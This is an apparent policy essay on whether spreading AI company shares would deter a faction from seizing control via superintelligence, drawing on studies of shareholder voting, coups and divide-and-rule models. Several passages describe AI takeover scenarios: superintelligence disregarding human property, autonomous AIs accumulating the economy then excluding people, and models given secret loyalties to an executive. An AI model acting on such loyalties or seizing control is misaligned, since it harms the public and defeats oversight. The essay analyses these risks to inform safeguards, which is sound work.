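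### Whether shares could survive superintelligence

Some writers expect AI shares to be worth moons or galaxies one day. *On Owning Galaxies* (the title is a joke at their expense) replies that property rights are entries in government databases, and that they last only while somebody with enough power enforces them. The argument is strongest when it considers, one by one, who might control a superintelligence:

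- If no human controls it, it has no reason to respect human property records. Several such AIs might respect one another's property, but people would not be parties to their agreement.
- If a chief executive controls it, he would not step down because the board reminded him that it had the legal right to remove him.
- If it cares about everyone's good, it has no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was built.

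Shares would keep their value only if the superintelligence followed existing law or the people who controlled it chose to honour them. Even an AI that followed the law might persuade owners to sign away their property. Even a commenter who defended the possibility of owning galaxies guessed that, if superintelligence is built, there is a more than 90 per cent chance it would ignore property rights.

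#### The powerful may need property among themselves

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that a chief executive would find it very hard to take control alone. AI companies publish specifications of how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. To make a model serve him personally, the chief executive would have to change the published specification or persuade the staff who train the model to use a secret one. Alexander pointed out that members of OpenAI's earlier safety teams criticised Sam Altman, then left and founded rival companies. Altman would also risk prison when he could become a trillionaire legally.

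Alexander concludes that a leader would need help from part of the existing business and political elite. These people are rich under the current rules, so they might insist on keeping money and property. Bostrom hopes powerful shareholders will have much the same motive.

Other commenters on *On Owning Galaxies* answered that the leader would need to win over far fewer people than all the owners of property. One added that a whole company might make its AI serve the company at everyone else's expense, and nobody would have to deceive the staff. In the more hopeful ending of AI 2027, the fictional scenario that Alexander cites, investors become extremely rich, but the small group that controls the AI remains above all of them.

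A faction's wealthy allies would insist on their own property rights, but would have less reason to care about a pensioner's. Her best hope is that the faction would find it simpler to honour everyone's shares than to decide whose to cancel. Even then, she would keep her income only as long as the faction found this convenient.

#### The transition may be slow, with many rivals

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander describes three ways ordinary politics might continue. Several AI companies could hold one another in check, many smaller institutions could run their own AI, or the government could control so much AI that no one could overthrow it. A plotter would then be unable to get a majority of powerful people on his side, as is the case today. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments will stay in charge and that voters will eventually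 tax away the largest fortunes.

Drago and Laine also expect a gradual transition with several competing powers, partly because robots will take time to build and improve. A slow transition would give shareholders and legislators time to act. But Drago and Laine expect governments to lose their reasons to invest in people anyway, because rivalry between states rewards whichever automates fastest.

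If Alexander is right, people's shares could survive because many independent organisations have strong AI. The number of such organisations has little to do with how many people own shares in them. Ten companies, each owned by one family, might restrain one another better than a hundred million shareholders could restrain a single company.

### Giving AI systems a stake in existing law

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees that once AI outcompetes people economically, people's wealth will depend on today's laws and property rights surviving. He therefore wants AI systems to have their own reasons to keep those laws. To give them those reasons, people would honour their contracts with AI systems, respect the systems' autonomy and welfare, and tax them at a rate that left them better off cooperating than leaving.

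Patel compares this to American workers supporting the elderly, which he estimates takes roughly a fifth of a six-figure salary. Workers pay because evading tax or emigrating would be worse for them, but they might leave if the rate were 99 per cent. Patel thinks people will have a strong bargaining position at first because they own the computers, factories and power supplies. AI systems that rented these under human law would grow faster than any that tried to build their own economy elsewhere.

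Guive Assadi makes a related argument for letting AI systems own property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), interviewer Daniel Filan summarizes part of it as the claim that property rights are a stable way for people to coordinate. Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights* notes that even successful "socialist" systems, such as the Nordic countries, came to accept secure private property. If AI systems owned property under the same law as people, an attack on people's property could also put the AI systems' property at risk.

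An AI that owned property might also refuse to help a faction, because it could lose that property if the faction destroyed the courts. But a faction would choose AI that obeyed orders and wanted nothing for itself. Letting AI own property therefore restrains a faction only if many of the most capable systems are independent enough to refuse. Those same systems could gradually acquire most of the economy. They might one day keep property law for themselves but stop applying it to people, as *On Owning Galaxies* warns.

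*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* raises a similar concern but recommends nearly the opposite. It proposes keeping AI strictly obedient to people and preventing populations of autonomous AIs that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. This would stop AI systems from acquiring the capital, but a faction trying to seize control would also want strictly obedient AI. Forethought's recommendation partly avoids both dangers, because an AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup does not need property or ambitions. However, developers would have to build such systems reliably and refuse any leader who asks for an exception.

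### How many people a seizure would still need

When Forethought published its report in April 2025, AI companies still had to give many researchers access to powerful models for their work. Once AI can develop AI, companies could replace those researchers, and perhaps only senior leaders would have access to the strongest systems.

As long as a company needs its employees, they can check its leaders' power. They can refuse an order, report it or threaten to resign together, as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But this check could fail well before AI replaces all of them. A chief executive could give only the sensitive work to AI, and the employees doing the rest might never see it.

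Whether a seizure succeeds depends on how many people could stop it by refusing to help. Suppose each person a faction needs has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing the plan, and owning shares would raise this to 10 per cent. If they decide independently and one refusal would stop the plan, the faction's chances of success are as follows.

| People the faction needs | Chance that all cooperate, without shares | Chance that all cooperate, with shares |
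|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| 10 | 60 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 3 | 86 per cent | 73 per cent |

Shares make the largest difference when the plan depends on more than a few people but far fewer than 100, and only if those particular people own them. A plan that depends on 100 people almost certainly fails even if nobody owns a share, while one that depends on three usually succeeds even if all three do. A real faction would succeed more often than the table shows, because it would pick people it trusted, and each would be less likely to refuse after seeing the others agree.

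Companies and governments could partly measure how many people a faction would need to seize control. Forethought recommends that AI companies have a team try, under realistic conditions, to gain unauthorised access to their models or give them secret loyalties. The team could also record how many employees would have to cooperate or ignore what was happening. An army could work out the smallest number of officers needed to command enough autonomous weapons to hold the capital. Legislators could ask for both numbers every year. The claim that shares will not matter would look premature if the numbers stayed in the hundreds as AI took over more of the work. If they fell to three or four, another hundred million shareholders would hardly change the faction's chances.

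## Whether owning shares changes how people act politically

A faction that needs ten people to cooperate can fail if each becomes slightly more willing to refuse. Economists and political scientists have tested parts of the idea that owning shares would make people more willing to refuse. Some gave shares to randomly chosen people, and others studied places where many people became shareholders at once.

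An engineer who receives shares in the AI company she works for might become more likely to tell a pollster that chief executives should obey the law, to vote for politicians who would make them obey it, or to refuse an order that would give her own chief executive secret control of a model. Only the refusal would risk her career or hinder a faction that needs her help, but most of the evidence is about opinions and votes.

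### Shares can change votes

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) describe an experiment they ran before Israel's March 2015 election. They offered financial assets to 1,036 randomly chosen Jewish Israeli voters and none to another 309. The assets were worth about $50 or $100, when the average Israeli earned about $80 a day. Most of them tracked the price of an Israeli or Palestinian company or stock index. Each week, for up to seven weeks, participants could trade a tenth of their holdings. Anyone who didn't enter a decision lost that tenth.

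People who guess what an experiment is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. Jha and Shayo therefore asked their political questions in a separate survey that seemed unrelated to the trading. When they later asked participants what researchers could learn from the trading study, only one mentioned the election.

Among people offered assets, 30.9 per cent voted for left-wing parties, compared with 24.8 per cent in the control group. In Israel, these are mainly the parties that favour negotiating with the Palestinians. The right-wing parties, which are more sceptical of negotiations, got 31.2 per cent among those offered assets and 35.8 per cent in the control group. Adjusting for people's earlier votes and personal characteristics barely changes these gaps. If the assets had no effect, a gap as large as the one for left-wing parties would appear by chance in about one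 in 90 experiments, and a gap as large as the one for right-wing parties in about one in 15.

Centrist swing voters were twice as common in the experiment as in the electorate, but when Jha and Shayo reweighted the sample to match the electorate, the left still gained 4.3 points and the right lost 5.1. A year later, among the 943 people who answered a follow-up survey, those who had been offered assets were still about five points more likely to say they would vote for the left.

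All of these votes are self-reported, but Finland provides evidence from official election results. In the 1990s many Finns got their telephone service from local, customer-owned mutual companies, and a household had to own a certificate of participation to have a landline. In 1998 and 1999, three of the 17 mutuals became companies listed on the stock exchange, and more than 400,000 customers received shares in place of their certificates. About 120,000 of them had not owned listed shares before. The shares for one certificate were worth between €262 and €3,088 on the first day, depending on the company.

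Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2013), in *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, compared how about 2,300 postcode areas voted in the 1995 and 2003 parliamentary elections. The conversions raised the rate of share ownership by 49 to 71 per cent relative to other areas. On their most cautious estimate, this raised the main right-of-centre party's vote share from 12.5 to about 13.5 per cent in the average area. The published version gives a larger increase, of 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

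These effects are surprisingly large. Between 1995 and 2003, the proportion of residents who owned shares rose by about ten percentage points where a mutual had converted and by about two elsewhere, so the conversions added roughly eight. If only the new owners changed their votes, about one in eight of them would have had to switch to produce a one-point gain, and about one in three to produce a gain of 2.7 points. We can't tell from area totals who switched. New owners may have influenced their families, or the areas with conversions may have been changing for other reasons, since they were richer and more urban than the rest of Finland. Kaustia and colleagues tried to rule out those other reasons by matching each area with others that had similar residents and had voted similarly before the conversions, and they still found that the party gained.

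### Attention seems to matter more than the money

According to the deterrence argument, owners act to protect what they own. Jha and Shayo could test this because they cashed out a third of the asset group on the weekend before the election. These people had no holdings left to protect on polling day, yet their votes shifted left about twice as much as those of people who still held assets. Giving people $100 also shifted their votes hardly more than giving them $50.

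The participants seem to have changed their minds because of what they learned. They read more financial newspapers than the control group and knew more accurately how the stock market had performed. They were also more likely to expect that a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, although they did not expect to become richer themselves. Jha and Shayo calculate that these expectations, together with greater concern about economic issues, account for about 30 per cent of the increase in support for peace initiatives, but there is no firm explanation for the rest.

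In Finland, the same people owned the same companies before and after the conversions, so the change in legal form did not make them richer. It did give them a small reason to want lower taxes. At the largest company, customers lost a discount of about €60 a year on their phone bills, and the company paid tax on the extra profit. Kaustia and colleagues put the extra tax at €15.60 a year for each customer, which is unlikely to decide many votes. They suggest that the listing made people notice they were shareholders and think about politics as investors. They reached this explanation by ruling out others and did not measure attention directly.

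Another experiment tried to separate the money from the experience of investing. Margalit and Shayo, in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, gave people in England money to invest over six weeks. Their earlier draft, *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (2017), describes how they divided about 2,700 adults at random in the spring of 2016:

- 1,560 people invested £50 of real money in the shares of companies such as Rolls-Royce.
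- 311 people chose among the same shares but used pretend money.
- 312 people invested £50 of real money in assets whose value followed the ratings of American baseball teams.
- 520 people invested in nothing.

About six in ten participants had never invested in the stock market before. Only those who invested real money in real shares clearly changed their opinions on inequality and redistribution. This suggests that both the money and the stock market matter, but the group with pretend money was small, and its result is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for real money.

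The English and Israeli results are compatible if a real stake makes people pay attention and they retain what they learn after they sell. In that case, someone who held AI shares for a year might still care what happens to AI companies after selling them. That would partly answer the worry that an owner who can sell has no reason to resist a seizure of control.

However, few real owners get this kind of education. In both experiments, people lost a tenth of their holdings if they skipped a week, whereas someone with a workplace pension can ignore it for decades. Even with £50 on offer, 28 per cent of the people whom Margalit and Shayo assigned to invest never made a single decision. A citizen whose shares sit in a public fund has nothing to decide. The fund could send her statements and ask her how to vote its shares, but if Kaustia and colleagues are right, her politics would change only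 if she also thought of herself as a shareholder. The Finnish customers had owned their phone companies for years before the listing changed how they voted.

Experiments with small stakes are also a poor test of Bostrom's argument, which depends on people with a great deal to lose. Nobody would vote just to protect a $50 stake. Jha and Shayo acknowledge that larger holdings could give people a direct financial motive, and an investor with half her wealth in AI shares might need no help noticing a threat to them.

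### Owners may defend prices instead of institutions

Wide ownership can deter a seizure of control only if owners would oppose it even when their shares might survive. The studies mostly show owners moving towards policies that are good for investors, which doesn't establish that they would oppose such a seizure.

In England, investing moved people's values to the right by 9 to 12 per cent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, and by 11 to 14 per cent if they invested real money in real shares. VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, a summary by Margalit and Shayo, reports that most of this change remained a year later. The investors also became less supportive of measures such as higher taxes on share gains and limits on pay in finance, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

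The largest effect was on views about National Insurance, the contributions that help pay for British state pensions. After the six weeks, people who had invested real money in shares were about 7.5 percentage points more likely than the control group to favour letting workers put some of their contributions into the stock market. The Brexit referendum unsettled the markets during the experiment, and support for the idea fell from 33.7 to 24.2 per cent in the control group, but only from 35.5 to 31.7 per cent across all the groups that invested. Investing seems to have helped people keep their confidence in the market rather than made the idea more popular.

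An owner who is confident in markets might object to confiscation, but also to audits and safety rules that would make a seizure harder. Margalit and Shayo measured opinions about taxes, fairness and regulation. A person with any view on those subjects could still tolerate a leader who ignores the courts, as long as he is good for business.

The Finnish votes raise the same difficulty. The party that gained was friendlier to markets, but it was competing in an ordinary election whose result everyone would accept. We can infer from the votes that people wanted different policies, but not whether they would have defended the election itself.

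American bondholders in 1920 are a clearer case of people voting over an asset's price. During the First World War the government sold liberty bonds to ordinary households, and the bonds had lost value by the 1920 election, while a Democrat was president. Hilt and Rahn's *Financial Asset Ownership and Political Partisanship* finds that counties where more people owned the bonds turned against the Democrats in the presidential elections of 1920 and 1924. Patriotic counties might have bought more bonds and also voted differently for other reasons. To separate out the effect of owning bonds, Hilt and Rahn use the influenza epidemic of autumn 1918, which disrupted the largest sales campaign more in some places than in others.

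The bondholders punished the people in power, which gives the deterrence argument some support. But they did so because their bonds had lost value, and a faction that kept share prices high would give owners no such grievance. Owners who vote according to share prices might even blame the officials who tried to stop a seizure, if the struggle made the market fall.

The Israeli experiment seems partly encouraging, because participants cared about the national economy more than their own holdings and became more willing to accept Arab parties in a governing coalition. But they mainly came to favour concessions to end a conflict, such as dividing Jerusalem and accepting a Palestinian state, apparently because they now saw continued conflict as a greater economic risk. Cautious people changed their views on concessions the most.

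That reasoning could discourage resistance to a takeover. If a faction had already seized the data centres, opposing it could mean strikes, lawsuits, blackouts and perhaps fighting, which would hurt share prices. Someone who had learned to consider the economic costs of conflict might prefer a settlement that left the faction in charge. The experiment shows that exposure to markets can make people more willing to compromise, but it doesn't show that shareholders would give in to a coup, which is very different from a peace process between two peoples.

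### Shareholders who opposed a king

The closest parallel to owners restraining an executive is the English civil war of 1642 to 1648, in which Parliament fought the king over which of them would have the final say. In *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes*, Jha (2015) uses 1,842 biographies to study which members of Parliament (MPs) supported Parliament's cause.

Shares were then fairly new. Jha's appendix dates the first joint-stock company, which became the Russia Company, to 1552 and the East India Company to 1599. Shares let people who were not merchants profit from overseas trade. But *Shares, Coalition Formation and Political Development*, an early version of the study, points out that overseas rights belonged chiefly to the executive, at the time the Crown. An MP who bought shares in an overseas company therefore had a new reason to want Parliament to control the government.

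Jha finds that owning shares strongly influenced whether an MP supported reform. According to a working paper passage quoted on Blattman's blog, this was chiefly true of MPs with no previous interests overseas. Merchants already had reasons to want limits on the king's power over trade, so shares changed their positions less.

Men who already distrusted the king may have been keener to buy shares. Jha therefore uses differences in whether MPs could legally sign binding share contracts when the chance to buy arose. This legal ability should depend less on an MP's politics than the decision to buy did. The resulting evidence is stronger than a simple comparison of owners and non-owners, though weaker than evidence from giving out shares by lottery.

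The case supports the hopeful view of ownership in two ways. The MPs were defending an institution as well as an investment, because Parliament's control over the government would protect their shares. They also took a serious risk, since a man who sided against a king in a civil war could lose his estate or his life.

Jha also finds that MPs were fighting over matters on which the king had wide discretion, such as overseas trade, rather than over property rights within England. This suggests that owning shares makes people want to restrain a ruler when he can easily destroy the shares' value. AI shares may meet this condition, since the commerce secretary's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed shareholders how much one official's decision might cost them.

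But the MPs had means of resistance that modern shareholders lack. They already met in one building, knew one another, and belonged to a body that could raise taxes and an army. Owning shares helped determine which side they took, but they could act on that choice because they sat in Parliament. Their example supports Bostrom's hope for powerful shareholders much more than it supports giving a few shares to everyone.

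A ruler can also use shares to make allies. In the Stanford Graduate School of Business article *How Financial Innovation Helped Start the English Civil War*, Jha says that financial mechanisms could help align political interests and reduce resistance to beneficial reforms. They might also reduce resistance to harmful changes. A faction that had captured an AI company could give shares in it to generals, judges and legislators, who would then lose money if anyone restored the old owners.

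### From changing a vote to taking a risk

The studies can be compared by what the owner's action would have cost.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Cost to the owner | What owners moved towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and Shayo, England | Opinions in surveys | None | Markets and lighter regulation |
| Jha and Shayo, Israel | Opinions and reported votes | An hour at most | Concessions for peace |
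| Kaustia and colleagues, Finland | Official votes by area | About an hour | The main right-of-centre party |
| Hilt and Rahn, United States | Election results by county | About an hour | The opponents of the party in office when bonds fell |
| Jha, England in the 1640s | MPs' support for reform | Possibly their property or lives | Parliament's control of the government |

People whose opinions change do not always change even their votes. In Israel, the assets changed religious and ultra-Orthodox participants' attitudes towards peace about as much as other participants'. But the effect on religious and ultra-Orthodox participants' votes was weaker, and too small to distinguish from chance. Most religious voters support religious parties, and a new view about borders was apparently not enough to make them switch. In the West Bank and the Jerusalem region, the estimated effect on votes was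 zero.

Owning shares also did little to make people more politically active. Jha and Shayo found no appreciable effect on turnout, perhaps because everyone in their sample had voted before. In Finland, a 10 per cent rise in share ownership was associated with a rise of about 0.24 per cent in turnout, which could easily be due to chance. Voting is one of the least demanding political acts, so if owning shares does not reliably get people to vote, there is little reason to assume that it would get an engineer to risk her career.

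Party loyalty is a further obstacle. The political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found in 2020 that few American voters would punish a politician on their own side for undemocratic behaviour. If the faction includes a popular president, a shareholder who voted for him may have to turn against her party as well as risk her job to oppose the faction. The Israeli experiment suggests that shares are least effective on people with strong political identities, and a faction would choose such people to help it.

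How much protection shares provide depends on how much of their effect on voting carries over to refusing. In the earlier example, a faction that needs ten people, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing, has about a 60 per cent chance of success. If shares raised the chance of refusing by six percentage points, the same as their effect on left-wing votes in Israel, the faction's chance would fall to about 31 per cent. If the danger of refusing cut that effect to a tenth, the faction's chance would fall only to about 56 per cent. Shares would be a substantial safeguard in the first case but nearly worthless in the second, and we cannot determine from studies of voting which is closer to the truth.

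The MPs are evidence that the effect can survive great danger, but they were unusual. As politicians, they already had a public role and could expect many colleagues to take the same side. An engineer who receives a suspicious order may be alone with her manager and not know whether anyone else has refused.

### How to measure resistance

A better experiment would record whether owners give something up to stop a breach of the rules. AI companies could run one on their own staff by adding a test of share ownership to the staged break-ins that Forethought recommends:

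1. Staff agree in advance that they may receive staged requests at some point in the next two years.
2. The company pays a randomly chosen half of them a large bonus in shares, and the other half the same amount in cash.
3. Months later, someone senior asks each person to skip a security check or give him private access to a model.
4. Outside researchers record who refuses, who reports the request and who goes along with it.

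The cash group is essential because a large bonus of any kind might make people more loyal to the company or more afraid of losing their jobs. The company would also have to give staff enough new shares to matter, since many of them already own some.

Such a test would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 5 to 10 per cent at the usual significance level. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent with the same probability would require about 8,100 in each group. Most companies could not supply that many people, but several could pool their results.

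The requests should also separate loyalty to the rules from loyalty to the share price. Some staff could be asked to break the company's rules in a way that would clearly make it more valuable, such as hiding a dangerous test result before a large sale of shares. Others could be given a lawful instruction that would reduce its value, such as delaying a product until an outside auditor has examined it. If shares make people defend institutions, the owners should refuse the first request more often than the cash group and accept the second at least as often. If shares only make people defend the price, the owners should be less likely than the cash group to refuse the first or accept the second.

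To study the general public, researchers could give one group AI shares they can trade, a second group a claim on a public fund, and a third group cash. A year later, they could give everyone £100 and let them donate part of it to a real legal campaign to protect shareholders' votes or the independence of the courts. Before participants decide, researchers could offer some of them compensation for not donating, which would test how much a faction would have to pay to buy them off. They could tell other participants how many people had already donated, to see whether they then give more or leave it to everyone else.

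Even with staged requests, the experiment would probably overestimate how often people would resist a real seizure. An engineer who has agreed to take part in a study may suspect that any strange order is a test, and she knows that nobody will imprison her for refusing. If owning shares made no difference even under those conditions, it would be hard to argue that it would lead people to resist a faction with soldiers.

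## Whether owners lose or gain when power is seized

Owning shares gives people a financial reason to resist a faction only if they expect its takeover to make those shares worth less. This applies to an engineer who might refuse an order, an investor who might hire a lawyer, and a pension fund that might vote against the board. If they expect the shares to rise under the faction, they have a financial reason to help it.

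A faction that seizes power may well let the owners keep their shares and dividends. Dividends cost little compared with the value of controlling the leading AI systems, and the faction's own members and backers probably hold shares too. Cancelling everyone's shares would give millions of people a grievance just when the faction was weakest. A chief executive who had made the systems secretly loyal to himself would have to keep paying dividends, because missing one would make people ask questions.

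A faction could also make the shares more valuable by scrapping safety rules, cutting the company's taxes or shutting down its rivals. Suppose AI shares would be worth 100 under current law, but investors see a one in five chance that Congress will pass a bill like Sanders's and halve each holder's stake. The shares would then trade at about 90. If a faction made such a bill impossible and changed nothing else, they would rise to 100, a gain of about 11 per cent. Investors might doubt that the faction would leave everything else alone, but share prices around past seizures of power give some idea of what investors have believed.

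### Chile in 1970 and 1973

Salvador Allende, a socialist who promised to nationalise much of the economy, won Chile's presidential election on 4 September 1970. Girardi and Bowles (2018), in *Institution shocks and economic outcomes*, found that shares on the Santiago stock exchange fell by 22 per cent on the first trading day after the vote, the largest one-day fall between 1961 and 2016. By the end of the month they had lost 48.6 per cent.

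Even that understates the loss, because prices before the election already allowed for some chance that Allende would win. Girardi and Bowles estimate from opinion surveys that about 14 per cent of the well-off people likely to own shares expected him to win. Dividing the fall in share prices by the remaining 86 per cent gives a full effect of about 56 per cent. They admit that this method is crude, since the proportion of people who expected him to win is not the same as the probability they gave to his winning.

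Chile's shareholders lost heavily when Salvador Allende was lawfully elected president. The army overthrew him on 11 September 1973 and set up a dictatorship under General Augusto Pinochet. When the stock exchange reopened on 17 September, shares rose by almost 80 per cent in a day, or 67 per cent after inflation.

To explain both movements, Girardi and Bowles use a simple rule for what investors will pay for part of a company:

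price = (profit ÷ capital) × (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the chance that the state takes the company without compensation. Share prices did not move most in the industries most sensitive to growth or wages, as they should have if those had been investors' main worries. In 1970 shares fell by nearly the same amount in every industry, and those that fell furthest were not the ones that rose most after the coup. Girardi and Bowles therefore think that changes in *c* explain most of the fall and the later rise. By 1973 nationalised firms produced 39 per cent of Chile's output outside farming, and the generals immediately promised to sell them back to private owners.

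This evidence helps rule out causes that affected some industries more than others, but it is weaker at ruling out causes that affected all of them. For example, investors in every industry may have hoped that the generals would stop Chile's inflation, which had an annualised rate of almost 1,600 per cent in mid-1973. Still, investors plainly did not treat the end of democracy as bad news for their shares.

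The Chilean owners could also take money out of their companies in 1970 instead of defending them. Listed companies paid record dividends between August and October, and Girardi and Bowles think many shareholders wanted to withdraw their wealth. Hoff and Stiglitz described the same temptation for owners of privatised factories.

Most Chileans did not do as well as the stock market. Escalante (2022), in *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle*, compares Chile's income per head with a weighted average of similar countries and finds that Chile did far worse for at least the first fifteen years after the coup. A person who lives mainly on wages can lose from a seizure that is good for her shares. If she earns 100 in wages and 5 in dividends, and a coup raises her dividends by 80 per cent but cuts her wages by 10 per cent, she is 6 worse off. Her wages therefore give her a reason to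 resist the coup, but she would lose that reason if AI replaced her at work.

### Investors who heard about coups in advance

During the Cold War, the United States secretly planned to overthrow several governments that had expropriated foreign companies. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, studied the share prices of those companies on the days officials approved the plans. They covered the five countries where the CIA had attempted to change the regime, the planning documents are now public, and the government had taken property from a publicly traded company: Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile.

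They used the documents to identify 22 dates on which someone senior secretly authorised, funded or called off a coup. For each date, they compared the company's four-day return with the return predicted from the wider market. They also allowed for how much each company had lost, because a coup would be worth more to a company that had lost everything.

In the four days after officials authorised a coup, shares in a company that had lost all its assets to expropriation would have risen by an average of 9.4 per cent. The real companies had lost assets worth about 18 per cent of their value on average, so their shares rose by roughly 1.6 per cent. When officials called a coup off, shares in a fully expropriated company would have fallen by 11.7 per cent. The effect disappeared when Dube and colleagues repeated the calculation with the dates moved forwards or backwards by up to 40 days.

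Somebody with secret information was evidently trading on it. Dube and colleagues cannot tell who, but companies and coup planners had close ties. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA when it planned the Guatemalan coup, had been a director of United Fruit, the company that stood to benefit. ITT, a telephone company with property in Chile, offered the CIA $1 million to overthrow Allende. For the four successful coups, about three-quarters of the total rise in share prices came from the secret authorisations, before anyone had seized power.

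Owners can deter a plot only if they would find out about it early enough to stop it. In this case, some investors apparently did find out early, but they responded by buying shares.

These owners were unusual, however, because the government had already taken their property and the plotters could give it back. Dube and colleagues chose the cases for that reason, so their results provide little evidence about owners whose property is safe. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the former shareholders of a company that a government had nationalised for too little money. They might well welcome a faction that promised to return the company, so a cheap nationalisation could give thousands of influential people a reason to support a coup.

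#### Two cases in which shares fell

Not every seizure pleased investors. A fully expropriated company would have lost an estimated 10 per cent or so while the Guatemalan coup was under way in June 1954, although this estimate is imprecise enough that the fall could be due to chance. The junta that first took over did not support returning United Fruit's property, and there were four interim governments in eleven days. On the first day of the new regime, a fully expropriated company would have gained an estimated 22.7 per cent. In Cuba, such a company would have lost about 5 per cent when the Bay of Pigs invasion failed in 1961.

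In Guatemala, investors seem to have doubted that the winners would return the property, and in Cuba they were disappointed that the attackers had lost, so neither fall looks like alarm about an attack on democracy. Investors could react very differently if a group seized power from a government that already protected property, because they would have much less to gain.

### Companies with friends in the Nazi party

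Germany in 1933 more closely resembles a seizure of power by bending legal procedures. The president lawfully appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January. Within eight weeks, Hitler's government had suspended civil liberties, held an election amid intimidation, and obtained a law that let it legislate without parliament.

Ferguson and Voth, in *Betting on Hitler*, collected monthly share prices for 751 firms on the Berlin stock exchange. They counted a firm as connected to the Nazis if it or its leading figures had given the party money or had supported it politically at a crucial moment, for example by signing a petition for Hitler's appointment. The 115 connected firms were much larger than the others and made up more than half of the market by value.

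Between mid-January and mid-March 1933, the connected firms' shares rose by 7.2 per cent and other firms' shares by 0.2 per cent. In the previous two months they had risen by 12 and 10 per cent respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap that opened after Hitler took office remains after adjusting for the firms' size and dividends.

When Hitler took power, German shares rose about as much as British and French shares, gaining 12 per cent between mid-January and June. Investors paid more for companies that had the new government's favour, while shareholders in companies without such connections neither gained nor lost much.

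Most of the connected firms' gain came after 10 February, in a month that included a private meeting between Nazi leaders and industrialists on the 20th. Hitler told the industrialists that private enterprise was incompatible with democracy. Hermann Göring added that the coming election would surely be "the last one for the next 10 years". The attendees then set up a campaign fund of three million Reichsmarks.

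This case is awkward for Bostrom's argument, which relies on powerful owners to defend the law that protects their property. Some of Germany's most powerful owners were told plainly that elections would end, and they helped fund the Nazi campaign in the last one. A faction needs only some of the large owners on its side, so the case matters even though these owners were not typical of German business. The historian Henry Turner found that before 1933 few large companies had given the Nazi party much, and many donors hedged by giving to several right-wing parties.

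A company's share price can also hold up when its owners are about to lose everything, because the price depends on what the next owner expects to earn. Shares in Jewish-owned firms did slightly worse than the rest of the market, though not by enough to rule out chance. Ferguson and Voth suggest that investors may have expected these firms to pass smoothly to non-Jewish owners, with little effect on profits.

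### Which owners gain

The formula for Chilean shares gives a rough test. Owners gain if profits multiplied by (1 − *c*), where *c* is the chance of confiscation, are higher after the seizure than before. Suppose investors put that chance at 56 per cent under a socialist government and 5 per cent under the military government that replaces it. Even if profits stay the same, the shares more than double in value, because (1 − *c*) rises from 0.44 to 0.95.

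Now suppose that property is already secure, with a 2 per cent chance of confiscation, and that a faction raises that chance to 20 per cent. Profits would have to rise by more than 22 per cent to keep the shares at their old price. A faction that takes over in a country with reliable courts cannot make owners much safer than they were, so it can please them only by making their companies more profitable.

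The case that wide ownership deters a seizure of power is strongest where the existing government treats shareholders well, because they have more to lose. Owners would probably lose if the faction seizing power wanted the companies for its own friends, as Russian officials did when they broke up the oil company Yukos, or if engineers and foreign customers left. Owners could gain if the old government had been about to confiscate their shares, or if the faction gave their company a monopoly. They would also have more to gain from the overthrow of a government that imposed heavy taxes and strict safety rules on AI companies, even if those policies were wise.

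Diversified owners are not necessarily more likely than other owners to oppose a seizure of power. In Schmidt's model, people who own a little of every company oppose a government that takes from the successful ones. But someone who owned the whole Berlin stock market in January 1933 would have had more than half of her holdings, by value, in firms connected to the Nazis. If her connected and unconnected shares had each earned their group's average return, she would have gained about 4 per cent by mid-March. Likewise, if a faction favoured the largest AI companies, an index fund would hold more of the winners than of the losers.

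### How a ruler keeps two victims apart

Owners who expect to lose may still do nothing if the faction can set them against each other. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, 2004) models how a ruler can rob nearly everyone and stay in power by dividing them. The ruler faces two groups of producers and falls only if both turn against him.

1. The ruler taxes both groups heavily.
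2. One group can propose to remove him.
3. Before the other group answers, he changes his policy. He imposes a punishing tax on the group that made the proposal and offers the money to the other.
4. The other group decides whether to join the challenge or take the money.
5. The first group foresees that the other will take the money, so it never makes the proposal.

The ruler never has to pay the bribe. Both groups keep paying the heavy tax, although together they could remove him at any time. Acemoglu and his co-authors use the model to interpret the rule of Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic.

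The bribe has to be large, because the loyal group gives up the extra income it would have kept in later years without the ruler. Suppose two groups each earn 100 a year and he normally takes 60 from each. If one group challenges him, the most he can offer the other from that year's earnings is 200, which is its own 100 untaxed plus the challengers' 100. After that, the loyal group goes back to keeping 40 a year. If it had joined the challenge, it would have kept 100 every year. Loyalty pays better over two years (240 against 200) but worse over three (280 against 300).

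A ruler with another source of money can buy loyalty for longer. With an extra 150 from oil to spend on the bribe, he could make loyalty pay better over five years (510 against 500). In the model, too, foreign aid, natural resources and a short-sighted opposition help such rulers stay in power. A captured AI company's revenue could serve the same purpose as oil.

Shares make it particularly easy to punish one group and reward another. Suppose staff own 20 per cent of an AI company, pension funds 30 per cent and everyone else 50 per cent. If the staff protest and the faction cancels their shares, the pension funds' portion rises to 37.5 per cent and the faction gives up nothing. The faction could announce in advance that it would cancel the shares of whichever group of owners went to court first. Each group would then have a reason to let another go first and to stay quiet when it did.

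But the ruler in the model must be able to respond after one group has acted and before the other decides. If the staff and the pension funds acted at the same time, or had already given their votes to a joint trustee, he would have no loyal group to reward. The group he hopes to win over must also believe his promise of a reward, and a faction that has just disregarded other people's property rights would find it harder to convince them.

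### What it costs to buy off an owner

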